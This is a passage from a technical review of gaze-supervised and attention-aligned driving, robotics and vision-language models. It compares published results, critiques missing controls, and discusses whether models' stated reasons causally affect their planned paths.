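The rise in IoU from 0.13 to 0.22 partly reflects what the network was trained to do. The triplet loss trains it to react when a certain blur covers the places people looked at, and the saliency maps measure its reaction to the same blur. The IoU test also used the human drives that supplied the training gaze. A stricter test would use new drives and a different change to the image, such as removing a pedestrian or turning a red light green. The team also gives no IoU for a fixed central map, so centre bias could account for part of the rise.

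Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that blurred pictures differ from normal camera images and that their method ignores peripheral vision. They show examples in which the saliency moved towards traffic lights and the space ahead of the car, but do not report how often each version ran a red light or failed to restart. The results therefore do not show whether gaze supervision fixed the fault that prompted the study.

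In an independent test on 15 Atari games, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the triplet loss improved on plain imitation by only 1.3% on average, and by 0.6% when the frames included a misleading marker. The loss in their own method, GABRIL, improved scores by 13.0% and 27.1% in the same two conditions. This loss turns the activity in the network's last convolutional layer into a map and penalises the squared difference between that map and a gaze map. The gaze map includes where the player looked shortly after each frame as well as before it, because people often look at things just before they become important.

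In CARLA, the same team recorded 71 minutes of expert driving on ten tasks chosen for their risk of causal confusion. GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% under new weather and lighting. The triplet loss came second, with a little over half that improvement. The team trained only one network per method, so the order could easily change if they repeated the experiment.

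Gaze supervision may work without gaze data for every frame. In two Atari games, GABRIL still worked reasonably well with a fifth of the gaze data. *FocusDrive* describes a planner that had focus labels for only 13.1% of its training scenes, though its planning test uses traffic that does not react to the car.

### Object masks in place of gaze

If the synthetic gaze helped by marking important objects, it should be possible to leave out gaze altogether. Porres and colleagues did this with CIL++, a driving network that sees through three cameras and passes their images through four attention layers. CARLA's own labels supplied a mask of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road edges within 20 or 40 metres of the car, depending on the town. The attention loss compares the mask with the weights in the last attention layer:

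L = control error + 10 × KL(object mask, attention weights)

The team trained on 14 hours of driving in one town and tested in another town, in weather not seen during training. The ± figures in the table are standard deviations over three test runs.

| Use of the masks | Routes completed (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 ± 8 | 60 ± 5 |
| Extra input channel | 42 ± 7 | 59 ± 5 |
| Blacking out the rest of the image | 66 ± 9 | 77 ± 7 |
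| Attention loss during training | 79 ± 13 | 86 ± 8 |
| Attention loss with noisy masks | 71 ± 6 | 80 ± 7 |

The attention loss nearly doubled the share of completed routes, and most of the gain remained when the team added errors to the masks. The effect was largest with little data. After four hours of training data, the network completed 65% of routes with the loss and 16% without it. After 55 hours, it completed 73% of routes on a harder test with the loss and 70% without it, but the loss still raised the driving score from 36 to 58 because the network committed fewer infractions.

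These gains are much larger than those Biswas and colleagues found, but the two experiments used different networks and tests. Porres and colleagues did not try random masks or a fixed central mask, so some of the benefit could come from restricting attention in any way. The three test runs show how much the score varies with traffic, but not how much it would vary if the team retrained the network.

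The attention maps also became easier to read, with clear outlines of cars and lane markings. The loss trained the weights to form those outlines, so their presence does not show that the steering depends on them. The team notes that the original CIL++ produced unreadable maps even when it drove perfectly, so an unreadable map is weak evidence of bad driving.

### Predicting turns from a single frame

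*Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (Koorathota, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used real gaze with a much simpler task. Its network receives one frame from just before a turn and predicts whether the driver will go left or right, but does not control the car. The frames came from 10 people in a virtual town (6,006 frames) and from DR(eye)VE (728 frames).

To compute the loss, they multiply the attention weight on each image patch by the value of the human gaze map there and add up the results. They average this sum I over all 12 layers and the 12 sets of weights in each layer. The total loss is

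L = (1 − λ) × classification error + λ / sigmoid(I)

The sigmoid function maps I into a narrow range, which keeps the gaze term on a similar scale to the classification error. The gaze term shrinks as more attention falls where people looked. The table gives the accuracy on DR(eye)VE for each weight λ, averaged over ten splits of the data.

| λ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 66.4 |
| 0.01 | 63.2 |
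| 0.1 | 67.5 |
| 0.2 | 64.7 |
| 0.8 | 73.9 |
| 1 (gaze loss only) | 46.4 |

With the gaze loss alone, accuracy fell to chance, much as driving collapsed in Biswas and colleagues' version without a control loss. Accuracy and agreement with gaze were both highest at λ = 0.8. But accuracy shows no clear trend across the other values, and the team seems to have chosen the best λ by its accuracy on the test frames. This probably exaggerates the gain of 7.5 points, or about 11 of the 146 test frames. A smaller, five-layer network trained without gaze reached 70.0%, and the difference from the best gaze network was not statistically significant.

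In the virtual town, gaze supervision raised overall accuracy from 65.1% to 67.9%, which was not a significant gain. In thick fog, accuracy rose significantly, from 69.8% to 74.7%. Gaze in the virtual town may have partly revealed the correct answer, since a simple rule that predicted a turn towards the side the driver had looked at more was right 64.7% of the time. On DR(eye)VE, the same rule did no better than chance.

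Koorathota and colleagues also trained a network on images that showed only the area around the driver's fixations. Its accuracy in the virtual town was 63.4%, compared with 52.9% when they moved the visible area to a random place. On DR(eye)VE, the figures were 51.2% and 48.4%, both close to chance. The places drivers looked at on real roads were therefore almost useless alone for predicting the turn, yet rewarding attention to them seemed to improve accuracy. The loss might have worked by reducing overfitting to the few hundred training frames, as the random cues did in visual question answering. Training with the same loss and random gaze maps would have tested this.

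### AEGIS: gaze in reinforcement learning

*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included such a control. Its networks learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and receiving rewards, here 100 points for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision. The networks operate only the throttle and brake, while conventional software steers. Their input is an image in which the simulator has already labelled every pixel as car, road, pedestrian and so on.

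Twenty people drove six scenarios in virtual reality, which produced 600 minutes of gaze data. A gaze predictor trained on these recordings supplied the target maps. The full loss adds two terms to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

L = reinforcement loss + 0.05 × KL(predicted gaze, attention weights) + β × error in predicted time to collision

The gaze term applied only to the first 500 training steps, after which the network's attention could change freely. The weight β was 0.1 in two of the scenarios and zero in the others.

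In a left-turn scenario, networks with and without gaze guidance both succeeded in 71% of attempts in the town where they had trained. In a new town, the guided networks succeeded in 65% of attempts and the unguided ones in 33%. The unguided networks may have learned cues that existed only in the first town, since their attention in training fell on the pavement instead of the oncoming car. In a car-following scenario in a new town, the guided networks succeeded in 62% of attempts and the unguided ones in 18%.

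These averages come from five trained networks per method, and their results varied widely. The reported standard deviations imply a standard error of the difference of about 20 percentage points for the left turn and 27 for car following. Each gain is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

The other four scenarios involve a pedestrian or car hidden behind other vehicles. In these, the team replaced the predicted gaze with either random maps or class activation maps, a simpler method related to Grad-CAM. The table shows the success rates in percent.

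| Guidance | Pedestrian visible early | Pedestrian hidden | Car hidden at junction | Car visible through gaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 59 | 75 | 70 | 56 |
| Random maps | 23 | 43 | 72 | 65 | 51 |
| Class activation maps | 63 | 63 | 83 | 77 | 72 |
| Predicted human gaze | 66 | 72 | 84 | 79 | 75 |

Random maps did not help, so the content of the maps matters in this task. But class activation maps, which require no eye tracking, brought most of the improvement that human gaze did. Human gaze did better by about 4 points on average, less than the typical variation between training runs. Gaze had a practical advantage, since computing the activation maps roughly doubled the training time.

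Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether networks with more human-like attention received higher rewards. Agreement with predicted gaze accounted for 38% of the variation in reward in the left-turn scenario (p = 0.015) and a non-significant 13% in car following. Both analyses pool the guided networks with two kinds of unguided network. Guidance raised both agreement and reward, so the pooled data would show a correlation even if agreement made no difference among networks trained in the same way.

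In the left turn, the guided networks placed 33.5% of their attention on cars, compared with 22.0% for the predicted human gaze. The team considers this an improvement on human attention and says that removing the gaze term early in training made it possible. If the team is right, a score based on agreement with human gaze would penalise the networks for one of their strengths.

In a survey, 80 people watched videos of each network's driving with its attention map. On average, they ranked the guided network easiest to understand and safest. The guided network also drove better, so it is unclear how much of its ranking was due to the map and how much to the driving.

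### Robot policies and the strength of the penalty

Two studies of robot arms examine how strongly a network should match gaze. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs the arm's movements. Their loss is

L = action error + λ × KL(gaze map, attention weights)

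The attention weights come from the last layer that combines images with language. A predictor trained on first-person videos generates the gaze maps. The average success rate over four sets of simulated tasks depended heavily on λ.

| λ | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 82.0 |
| 0.001 | 90.8 |
| 0.01 | 82.2 |
| 10 | 41.6 |

A weak penalty helped, one ten times as strong made almost no difference, and a very strong one halved the success rate. Porres and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 10. The two studies' weights are not directly comparable because the action errors are on different scales, but the target maps may also matter. A gaze map covers only a few places, whereas an object mask covers nearly everything relevant to driving, so a network forced to match a gaze map closely may have too little attention left for the rest.

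Pani and Yang also varied the source of the maps on one set of tasks, which tests whether the arm can find an object from a description of its position.

| Training method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No gaze | 85.9 |
| Uniform maps | 57.1 |
| Gaze predicted from single frames | 86.3 |
| Gaze predicted from video | 95.5 |
| Gaze predicted from video, after further training on human recordings | 94.8 |
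| Images sharp only around the predicted gaze | 78.5 |

The large loss with uniform maps shows that the penalty does not help with just any map. But uniform maps are a harsh control, because they train the network to spread its attention over everything, including the empty table. Maps of the objects named in the instruction would have been a better test of whether gaze adds anything. Extra training on recordings from people who watched videos of the tasks brought no improvement.

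Pani and colleagues later used gaze from the people operating the arm and again found that it worked best as a weak penalty. Over 18 real tasks, the penalty raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%.

Pani and Yang measured agreement as the share of the gaze map that fell within the ten of 256 image patches with the most attention. Gaze supervision raised this share from 19% to 51%, and the arm succeeded more often. They did not report the share for the stronger penalties, so it is unknown whether agreement kept rising as the success rate fell.

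## Vision-language models and driver gaze

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Some recent models predict where a driver would look and produce an explanation, while others plan a path and describe what they are responding to. These written reasons seem to supply detail that a gaze map lacks. A bright patch over a crossing might indicate the pedestrian or only the painted stripes, but a written explanation that a pedestrian is about to step out appears to resolve the ambiguity.

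The sentence is also just an output of the model, though, so it needs its own evidence. It may name something that the map does not mark, and the model might have planned the same path whatever it wrote. Models learn to give reasons from written examples, and the source of those examples also matters. The reason given for a driver's glance may come from the driver, an annotator who watched the video afterwards, or another model.

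### Models with no gaze training

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models trained only to describe pictures attend where people look. They built four models by pairing each of two image encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with each of two text decoders. The decoders were an LSTM, an older recurrent design that passes a summary of the sentence from word to word, and a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. They trained all four on the same captions.

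Forty-nine people then looked at 200 photographs while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Some described the scene, and the others said what one person in the photograph was paying attention to (the social task). The team scored each model's attention weights by their rank correlation with each person's gaze map, divided by the average correlation between two people's maps. The table also shows how widely each map was spread, as a number of equally weighted patches, and how similar a model's maps were for the two tasks.

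| Encoder and decoder | Social task (% of human ceiling) | Description task (% of human ceiling) | Patches attended, out of 196 | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 88.8 | 89.0 | about 195 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81.3 | 82.5 | about 195 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional, Transformer | 73.8 | 60.3 | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, Transformer | 56.6 | 46.8 | 121–148 | 0.35 |
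| People | 100 | 100 | 18–26 | 0.66 |

The maps that agreed best with human gaze were almost uniform, which is possible because a rank correlation uses only the order of the values. If a person's gaze map has values of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 on three patches, a model with weights of 0.3335, 0.3333 and 0.3332 gets a perfect score. The LSTM decoders also did better on five other measures, so the choice of measure does not fully explain the result. Christian and colleagues suggest that people look around a new picture to see what is in it, and that a map covering everything also covers these exploratory glances.

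The LSTM maps changed less between the tasks than human gaze did, and the Transformer maps changed more. Some of that change may come from training, because the team fine-tuned each model on social captions before the social task. The two decoders also differ in size, so the LSTM's better agreement may not come from its recurrent design.

The percentages are relative to agreement between people, which was itself low. Two people's gaze maps correlated at only 0.27 on the social task and 0.25 on the description task, so even the best model's correlation was below 0.25. On the description task, a 2006 formula that only marks the parts of a picture that stand out did as well as the best model. The Transformers also had an advantage, because the team used whichever of their 32 attention heads (separate sets of attention weights) best matched human gaze. Someone who chose among these four models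 by agreement alone would pick the one whose attention map is least informative about which parts of the picture the model uses.

Commercial-scale models match human gaze more closely when they are asked where they would look. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested two off-the-shelf models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, on 4,887 photographs. The models were asked to mark every place they would examine, either to find a named object or to memorise the scene. For each photograph, Zhang compared these points with the gaze of ten people who had searched it and ten who had memorised it.

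The 2,413 photographs without the target object are the most informative, because the model could not simply point to it. Qwen's search points correlated at 0.45 with the gaze of people searching and 0.19 with that of people memorising. Its memorising points correlated at 0.48 with the gaze of people memorising and 0.35 with that of people searching. Gemma showed the same pattern. The models evidently encode that a missing bottle is more likely to be on a table than on the ceiling, and can use this to predict where people will search. They were much worse at predicting the order in which people looked. In the search task, the sequence of Qwen's and Gemma's points matched the sequence of human fixations hardly better than a shuffled one.

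Zhang also extracted attention weights from the two models. These weights matched human gaze less well than the points the models gave on request, though they still changed with the task in the right direction. A model may therefore be able to point to where a person would look while its own attention is elsewhere.

Both studies used still photographs, and nobody was controlling a vehicle. Zhang notes that any use in driving would need testing on moving scenes. In *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2025) released about 1,400 driving frames with human gaze maps, which could be used for a comparison on road scenes. They transfer the gaze maps to a grid showing the layout of the road users, signs and lights. The frames are also still images, so they can't show whether a model attends to a hazard in time.

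### Where W3DA's reasons come from

Other models learn from driver gaze directly. *Where, What, Why* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces W3DA, a dataset for training models to predict where drivers look, what they are looking at and why. Its gaze data comes from four existing datasets: DR(eye)VE and Look Both Ways for ordinary driving, BDD-A for critical situations, and DADA-2000 for accidents.

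Most driving frames resemble the ones before them, so the team kept a frame only if the gaze map, the scene content or the content of the attended region had changed since the last frame it kept. It measured changes in the gaze map with KL divergence and changes in content with an image-comparison model. This left 69,980 frames from 3,548 videos, split almost evenly among the three kinds of driving.

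The vision-language model Qwen-VL-Max drafted the labels. Its input was each frame with the gaze map overlaid as a grey mask, and notes on the weather, the type of scene and what the car was doing. Its task was to count the attended regions, name what was in each, and explain why the driver was attending to it. Human experts corrected the drafts. The finished "what" labels average about 5 words and the "why" labels about 24.

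The reasons in W3DA are therefore a model's guesses, edited by people who were not driving. An expert can check that the cyclist in a label exists and that a driver would have good reason to watch the cyclist. Only the driver could say whether that was why they looked, and even the driver might not know. Each map in BDD-A and DADA-2000 pools the gaze of several viewers, so the reason in its label can't be attributed to a single person. The label gives one reason even if two viewers watched a cyclist for different reasons.

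The method also produces reasons for glances that had none. Gaze recordings contain blinks, saccades and tracking errors, and a stray point in DR(eye)VE may land on a shopfront the driver never saw. Qwen-VL-Max has to explain every region it finds under the mask. It also has information about the car's manoeuvre, which it can use to produce a suitable reason. The experts will have removed some of these mistakes, but false reasons that sound sensible are hard for them to spot.

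LLada, which Zhou and colleagues trained on W3DA, joins an image encoder to the language model Vicuna-7B. It generates text describing what the driver is attending to and why, along with a special marker. A decoder combines the model's internal state at that marker with the image features to produce the gaze map. The text and the map share much of their computation but may refer to different objects. LLada does not drive, so the reasons it gives are predictions about a human driver, not explanations of its own driving decisions.

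*Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (Hamid, Akbar and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, shows how far such descriptions are from expert judgement. The team selected moments in BDD-A when the gaze map changed sharply. GPT-4o drafted descriptions of what the driver was looking at, where they would probably look next and why it might matter, and experts revised them. The team trained the LLaVA model on 80 of these examples. Two experts also rated the descriptions for 30 test cases, without knowing which version of the model had written them, because a description can share many words with the reference and still name the wrong object.

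On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated LLaVA 1.25 on average without examples, 2.83 with one example, and 3.27 after training. Much of the improvement came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. Before rating, the experts read the reference description, an edited GPT-4o text, so they were partly judging how well the model reproduced it.

Researchers can instead record the reasons people give while they look. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, collected 7,109 gaze recordings from people who were reading charts, counting objects or searching pictures, and transcribed what they said as they worked. The team then trained the same model on different kinds of reasoning, each tied to places in the picture. They measured agreement with gaze in bits per fixation, and two halves of the human data agree with each other at 1.97 bits.

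| Reasoning used for training | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model without gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 |
| People's fixations with their own words | 50.2 | 0.96 |
| Model-written reason for every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 |
| The same, with fixations from other pictures | 55.8 | 0.01 |
| Model-written reasons for selected fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 |
| Model-written reasons with fixations as a loose guide | 65.3 | 0.84 |

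People's own words gave the lowest accuracy, though this does not make them less truthful. People thinking aloud leave much unsaid, so a model that imitates their speech may learn little about how to solve the problem. The model-written reasons also had an advantage because the team generated 25 for each recording and discarded any with wrong answers or contradictions.

Requiring a reason for every fixation produced the closest agreement with gaze, but accuracy was no better than when the model was trained with fixations from the wrong pictures. Using gaze as a loose guide worked best, but its lead of 1.1 points over training without gaze disappeared after further training by reinforcement learning, when both models reached 68.8%. The reasons most useful for training a model may therefore be quite different from the ones people had.

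### DualGaze-VLM: a gaze map for each object

*From Scene to Object*, which introduced the gaze predictor DualGaze-VLM, criticises the usual way of labelling gaze, in which a model receives the photograph and the gaze map together. The model may then describe a conspicuous object that nobody looked at. A predictor trained on such labels can produce text about a crossing pedestrian while its predicted gaze map covers the whole street.

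To prevent this, *From Scene to Object* relabels the W3DA frames. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, receives the photograph and a separate grey gaze map. It is instructed to find the bright areas of the gaze map before naming the objects there and giving a reason for each. A segmentation model, SAM3, then outlines the named objects. If it finds no confident match, it keeps up to three weaker candidates. A final step compares the outlines with the gaze map.

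The new labels should identify more accurately which object a bright area of the gaze map covers. They are no better evidence of why the driver looked there, since a model still writes the reasons after seeing the frame. The object can also be hard to identify when a blurred gaze map covers both a pedestrian and the parked car behind them.

DualGaze-VLM has two branches. One predicts the usual gaze map for the whole scene, and the other predicts a separate map for each object named in the text. The second branch turns the model's internal representation of the object's description into factors that strengthen some image features and weaken others. The words affect the map by design, so the two are more closely tied than in LLada. Like LLada, it predicts gaze and does not drive.

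*FocusDrive* compares several predictors on 21,985 test frames from W3DA. Each cell gives the KL divergence (lower is better), then the CC (higher is better).

| Gaze predictor | Ordinary driving | Critical situations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (no language) | 2.04 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 0.57 | 3.05 / 0.38 |
| LLada | 1.22 / 0.58 | 1.23 / 0.58 | 1.93 / 0.40 |
| DualGaze-VLM | 1.23 / 0.61 | 1.11 / 0.62 | 1.70 / 0.47 |
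| FocusDrive | 1.14 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 1.56 / 0.52 |

LLada has a much better KL than ConvNeXt, an ordinary image network, but its CC is only 0.01 to 0.02 higher. The language models also differ from ConvNeXt in size and pretraining, so the table does not show that giving reasons helps a model predict gaze. FocusDrive, which has the best scores in the table, produces its gaze map in a single pass before writing any explanation.

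### FocusDrive: choosing an object before planning

FocusDrive is also the name of a driving planner built on the same small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B. The planner outputs an object to focus on, then a driving plan, then the points of its path. It marks the object by adding a reference to one patch of the image. That patch's visual features become part of the input for everything the planner outputs afterwards, so the choice of object can influence the path.

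Its training labels record which object a human annotator judged important, not where a driver looked. Software first picked out training scenes with a risk of collision, and another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, proposed objects that might matter. An annotator then chose one, marked its location and corrected its description. The labels cover 13.1% of the training scenes, concentrated on those where a particular object helps to explain the driving decision. They may well guide a planner better than the gaze of real drivers, who also look at empty side roads and advertisements.

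In three main training stages, the planner practised describing and marking objects, learned complete sequences of focus, plan and path, and then improved by reinforcement learning. The benchmark score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collision avoidance, keeping to the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. After the second stage, FocusDrive scored 88.9, against 87.6 for a version that reasoned only in text. After reinforcement learning, the scores rose to 91.1 and 90.2. The next table breaks down the difference between the two versions after the second stage.

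| How the planner marks the object | Practice stage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No marked object, text reasoning only | No | 87.6 |
| Coordinates written as text | No | 88.2 |
| Coordinates written as text | Yes | 88.3 |
| Patch reference with image features | No | 88.6 |
| Patch reference with location only | Yes | 88.6 |
| Patch reference with image features | Yes | 88.9 |

Training the planner to name an object and write down its coordinates, without any special link to the image, produced about half of the 1.3-point gain. Using the image features of the chosen patch added 0.3 points over using its location alone. This is the best sign that the planner uses what it has selected, but the difference is small, comes from two separately trained planners, and was reported without a margin of error.

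None of these comparisons includes a planner trained on wrongly marked objects. This control would be worth running because Shrestha and colleagues found that, in visual question answering, cues marking irrelevant regions helped as much as human cues. The gains could also come from seeing more descriptions of objects during training, whether or not the planner relies on its selected object when it drives.

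Reinforcement learning also does not require the planner's stated focus to match its path, because the reward depends only on the quality of the path. A planner that named a parked van while steering around a cyclist would receive the full reward, although a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour discourages it from changing its descriptions completely.

*FocusDrive* shows scenes in which the planner names a sensible object and avoids a mistake that the text-only version makes. These examples make the reasoning look convincing, but testing whether the object affects the plan would require changing the selected object, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the planned path changes.

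### Gaze heads: an example of a causal test

A study of picture description shows how such an experiment can work. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) searched the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B for those that follow whatever the model is describing. They used six-panel comic strips because it is easy to tell which panel a description refers to. The study involved no human gaze, and the name "gaze heads" is only an analogy.

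They asked the model about each panel in turn and gave every head a score:

G = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

Here Aₖₖ is the share of the head's attention that falls on panel k when the question is about panel k. A head scores highly only if it attends strongly to the picture and moves to the correct panel each time. Gandikota and Bau call the 100 highest-scoring heads (8.7% of the total) "gaze heads". When the model described a whole strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

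The evidence up to this point was correlational, like agreement between a gaze map and an attention map. The team then intervened by forcing the image attention of these 100 heads onto one chosen panel, leaving the other heads alone, and asked the model what was happening in the strip. Its answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

The controls make this result convincing. Redirecting 100 other heads, chosen at random, gave 14.6%, so disturbing an arbitrary part of the model was not enough. Redirecting all the heads gave 0.9%, because the model produced nonsense. When the target panel changed every 50 words or word fragments, the descriptions followed the new order closely. The method also worked on ordinary photographs. The model named the object in the chosen area 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

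The experiment shows that these heads can control what the model describes, but not that the model relies on them alone or that the same heads would control a car's path. Not every model has them. Two LLaVA models reached only 39.0% and 35.3%, possibly because their image encoders stayed fixed during training. LLada follows LLaVA's design, so the same test might not work on it. FocusDrive is a better candidate, since redirecting only 10 heads in the original Qwen3-VL-2B gave 68.6%.

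### Has a driving model passed such a test?

No driving model appears to have passed a comparable test, though several studies have carried out parts of one. Passing would require that changing the object the model attends to or names changes its path in the expected way, and that suitable controls do not.

In a controlled test in *VLG-Drive*, replacing the cells the planner attended to most moved its path much more than replacing random cells. Zhang and colleagues also found that the strip of road the car was about to drive along made up 2.2% of the cells but received 12.9% of the attention. Drivers tend to look there too, so the planner's attention would probably agree fairly well with human gaze. But the planner produces no explanations, and the test did not isolate any one object, such as a pedestrian.

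In the experiment on Alpamayo-R1, Prasad and colleagues increased the model's attention to the vehicle ahead in the last eight layers, which moved the path by up to 17 centimetres on average. They did not try the same increase on an empty stretch of road or on a different vehicle, so the path may have responded to the disturbance rather than to the vehicle. They call this comparison the most important missing experiment.

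Alpamayo-R1's written reasons stayed exactly the same throughout, but this is not evidence that the text is robust, because a check of the software showed that the intervention had never reached the part of the model that writes. Someone reading the reasons could not have known that anything had altered the path.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tested whether the reasons a model writes affect the path it plans. The researchers edited the reasons, kept the images the same, and had the model plan again. Because any rewording might change the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The table gives the average change in the path in metres, and the last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

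| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning, so having some text in the right place seems to affect them more than its content does. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to changes in meaning, but its largest response was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

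The researchers also checked whether each model's path went in the direction given in its text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of the 202 scenes where its text described a move to the left or right. This agreement is weak evidence that the stated reasons affect the path, because negating the decision moved the path by only 2 centimetres, as the table shows. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path without either affecting the other.

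Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The test may be too strict for small movements, because it checks only which side the path ends on. A car that moves slightly right within its lane on a left-hand bend will still finish on the left.

The written reasons did better in a test that removed objects from the images. Image-editing software erased the object a model had named, along with its shadows and reflections, and the model planned again. The new reasons consistently left out the erased object, so they do depend on the camera images. The new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre in the new reason, so a reason can match the scene without determining the path.

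The model's path may instead depend on information it receives as text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes scenes in which a small sideways error in the written data about the car's motion led to a dangerous path, even though the model's reasoning about the scene was still correct. In one scene, the model planned a swerve although the car was stationary. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that some models derive the reason and the path separately from the same visual features, so the reason explains the path only after the fact. It recommends interventions to detect this.

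The nearest evidence that a gaze cue can affect an action comes from robot arms. In *Gaze Prompts* (2026), a gaze predictor draws a crosshair on the camera image where the operator would look. Across six tasks, the crosshair raised the success rate from 26.3% to 56.0%, and removing it after training lowered performance. The policy evidently uses the crosshair, but a model trained with any cue is likely to do worse without it. Moving the crosshair to a different object would show whether the arm follows it.

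A similar test on a driving model must allow for objects that should not change the path. *CausalDriveBench* separates active objects, which affect what the car is doing now, from dormant objects, which could soon affect it, and from distractors. A pedestrian at the kerb while the car has a green light is dormant. A good driver watches this pedestrian, and a good planner may name them, but erasing them from the image should not change the path. If the pedestrian is already stepping out, erasing them should make the car stop braking.

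FocusDrive would suit such a test because it explicitly marks the object it selects. In a scene with a parked van and a pedestrian stepping out, researchers could replace the reference to the pedestrian with one to the van before the planner writes its plan. As a control, they could move the reference to another patch on the same pedestrian, which should make almost no difference. If the planner relies on the selected object, switching to the van should weaken its braking. If it brakes just as hard, the information about the pedestrian must come from the rest of the image, and the selected object does not determine the path.
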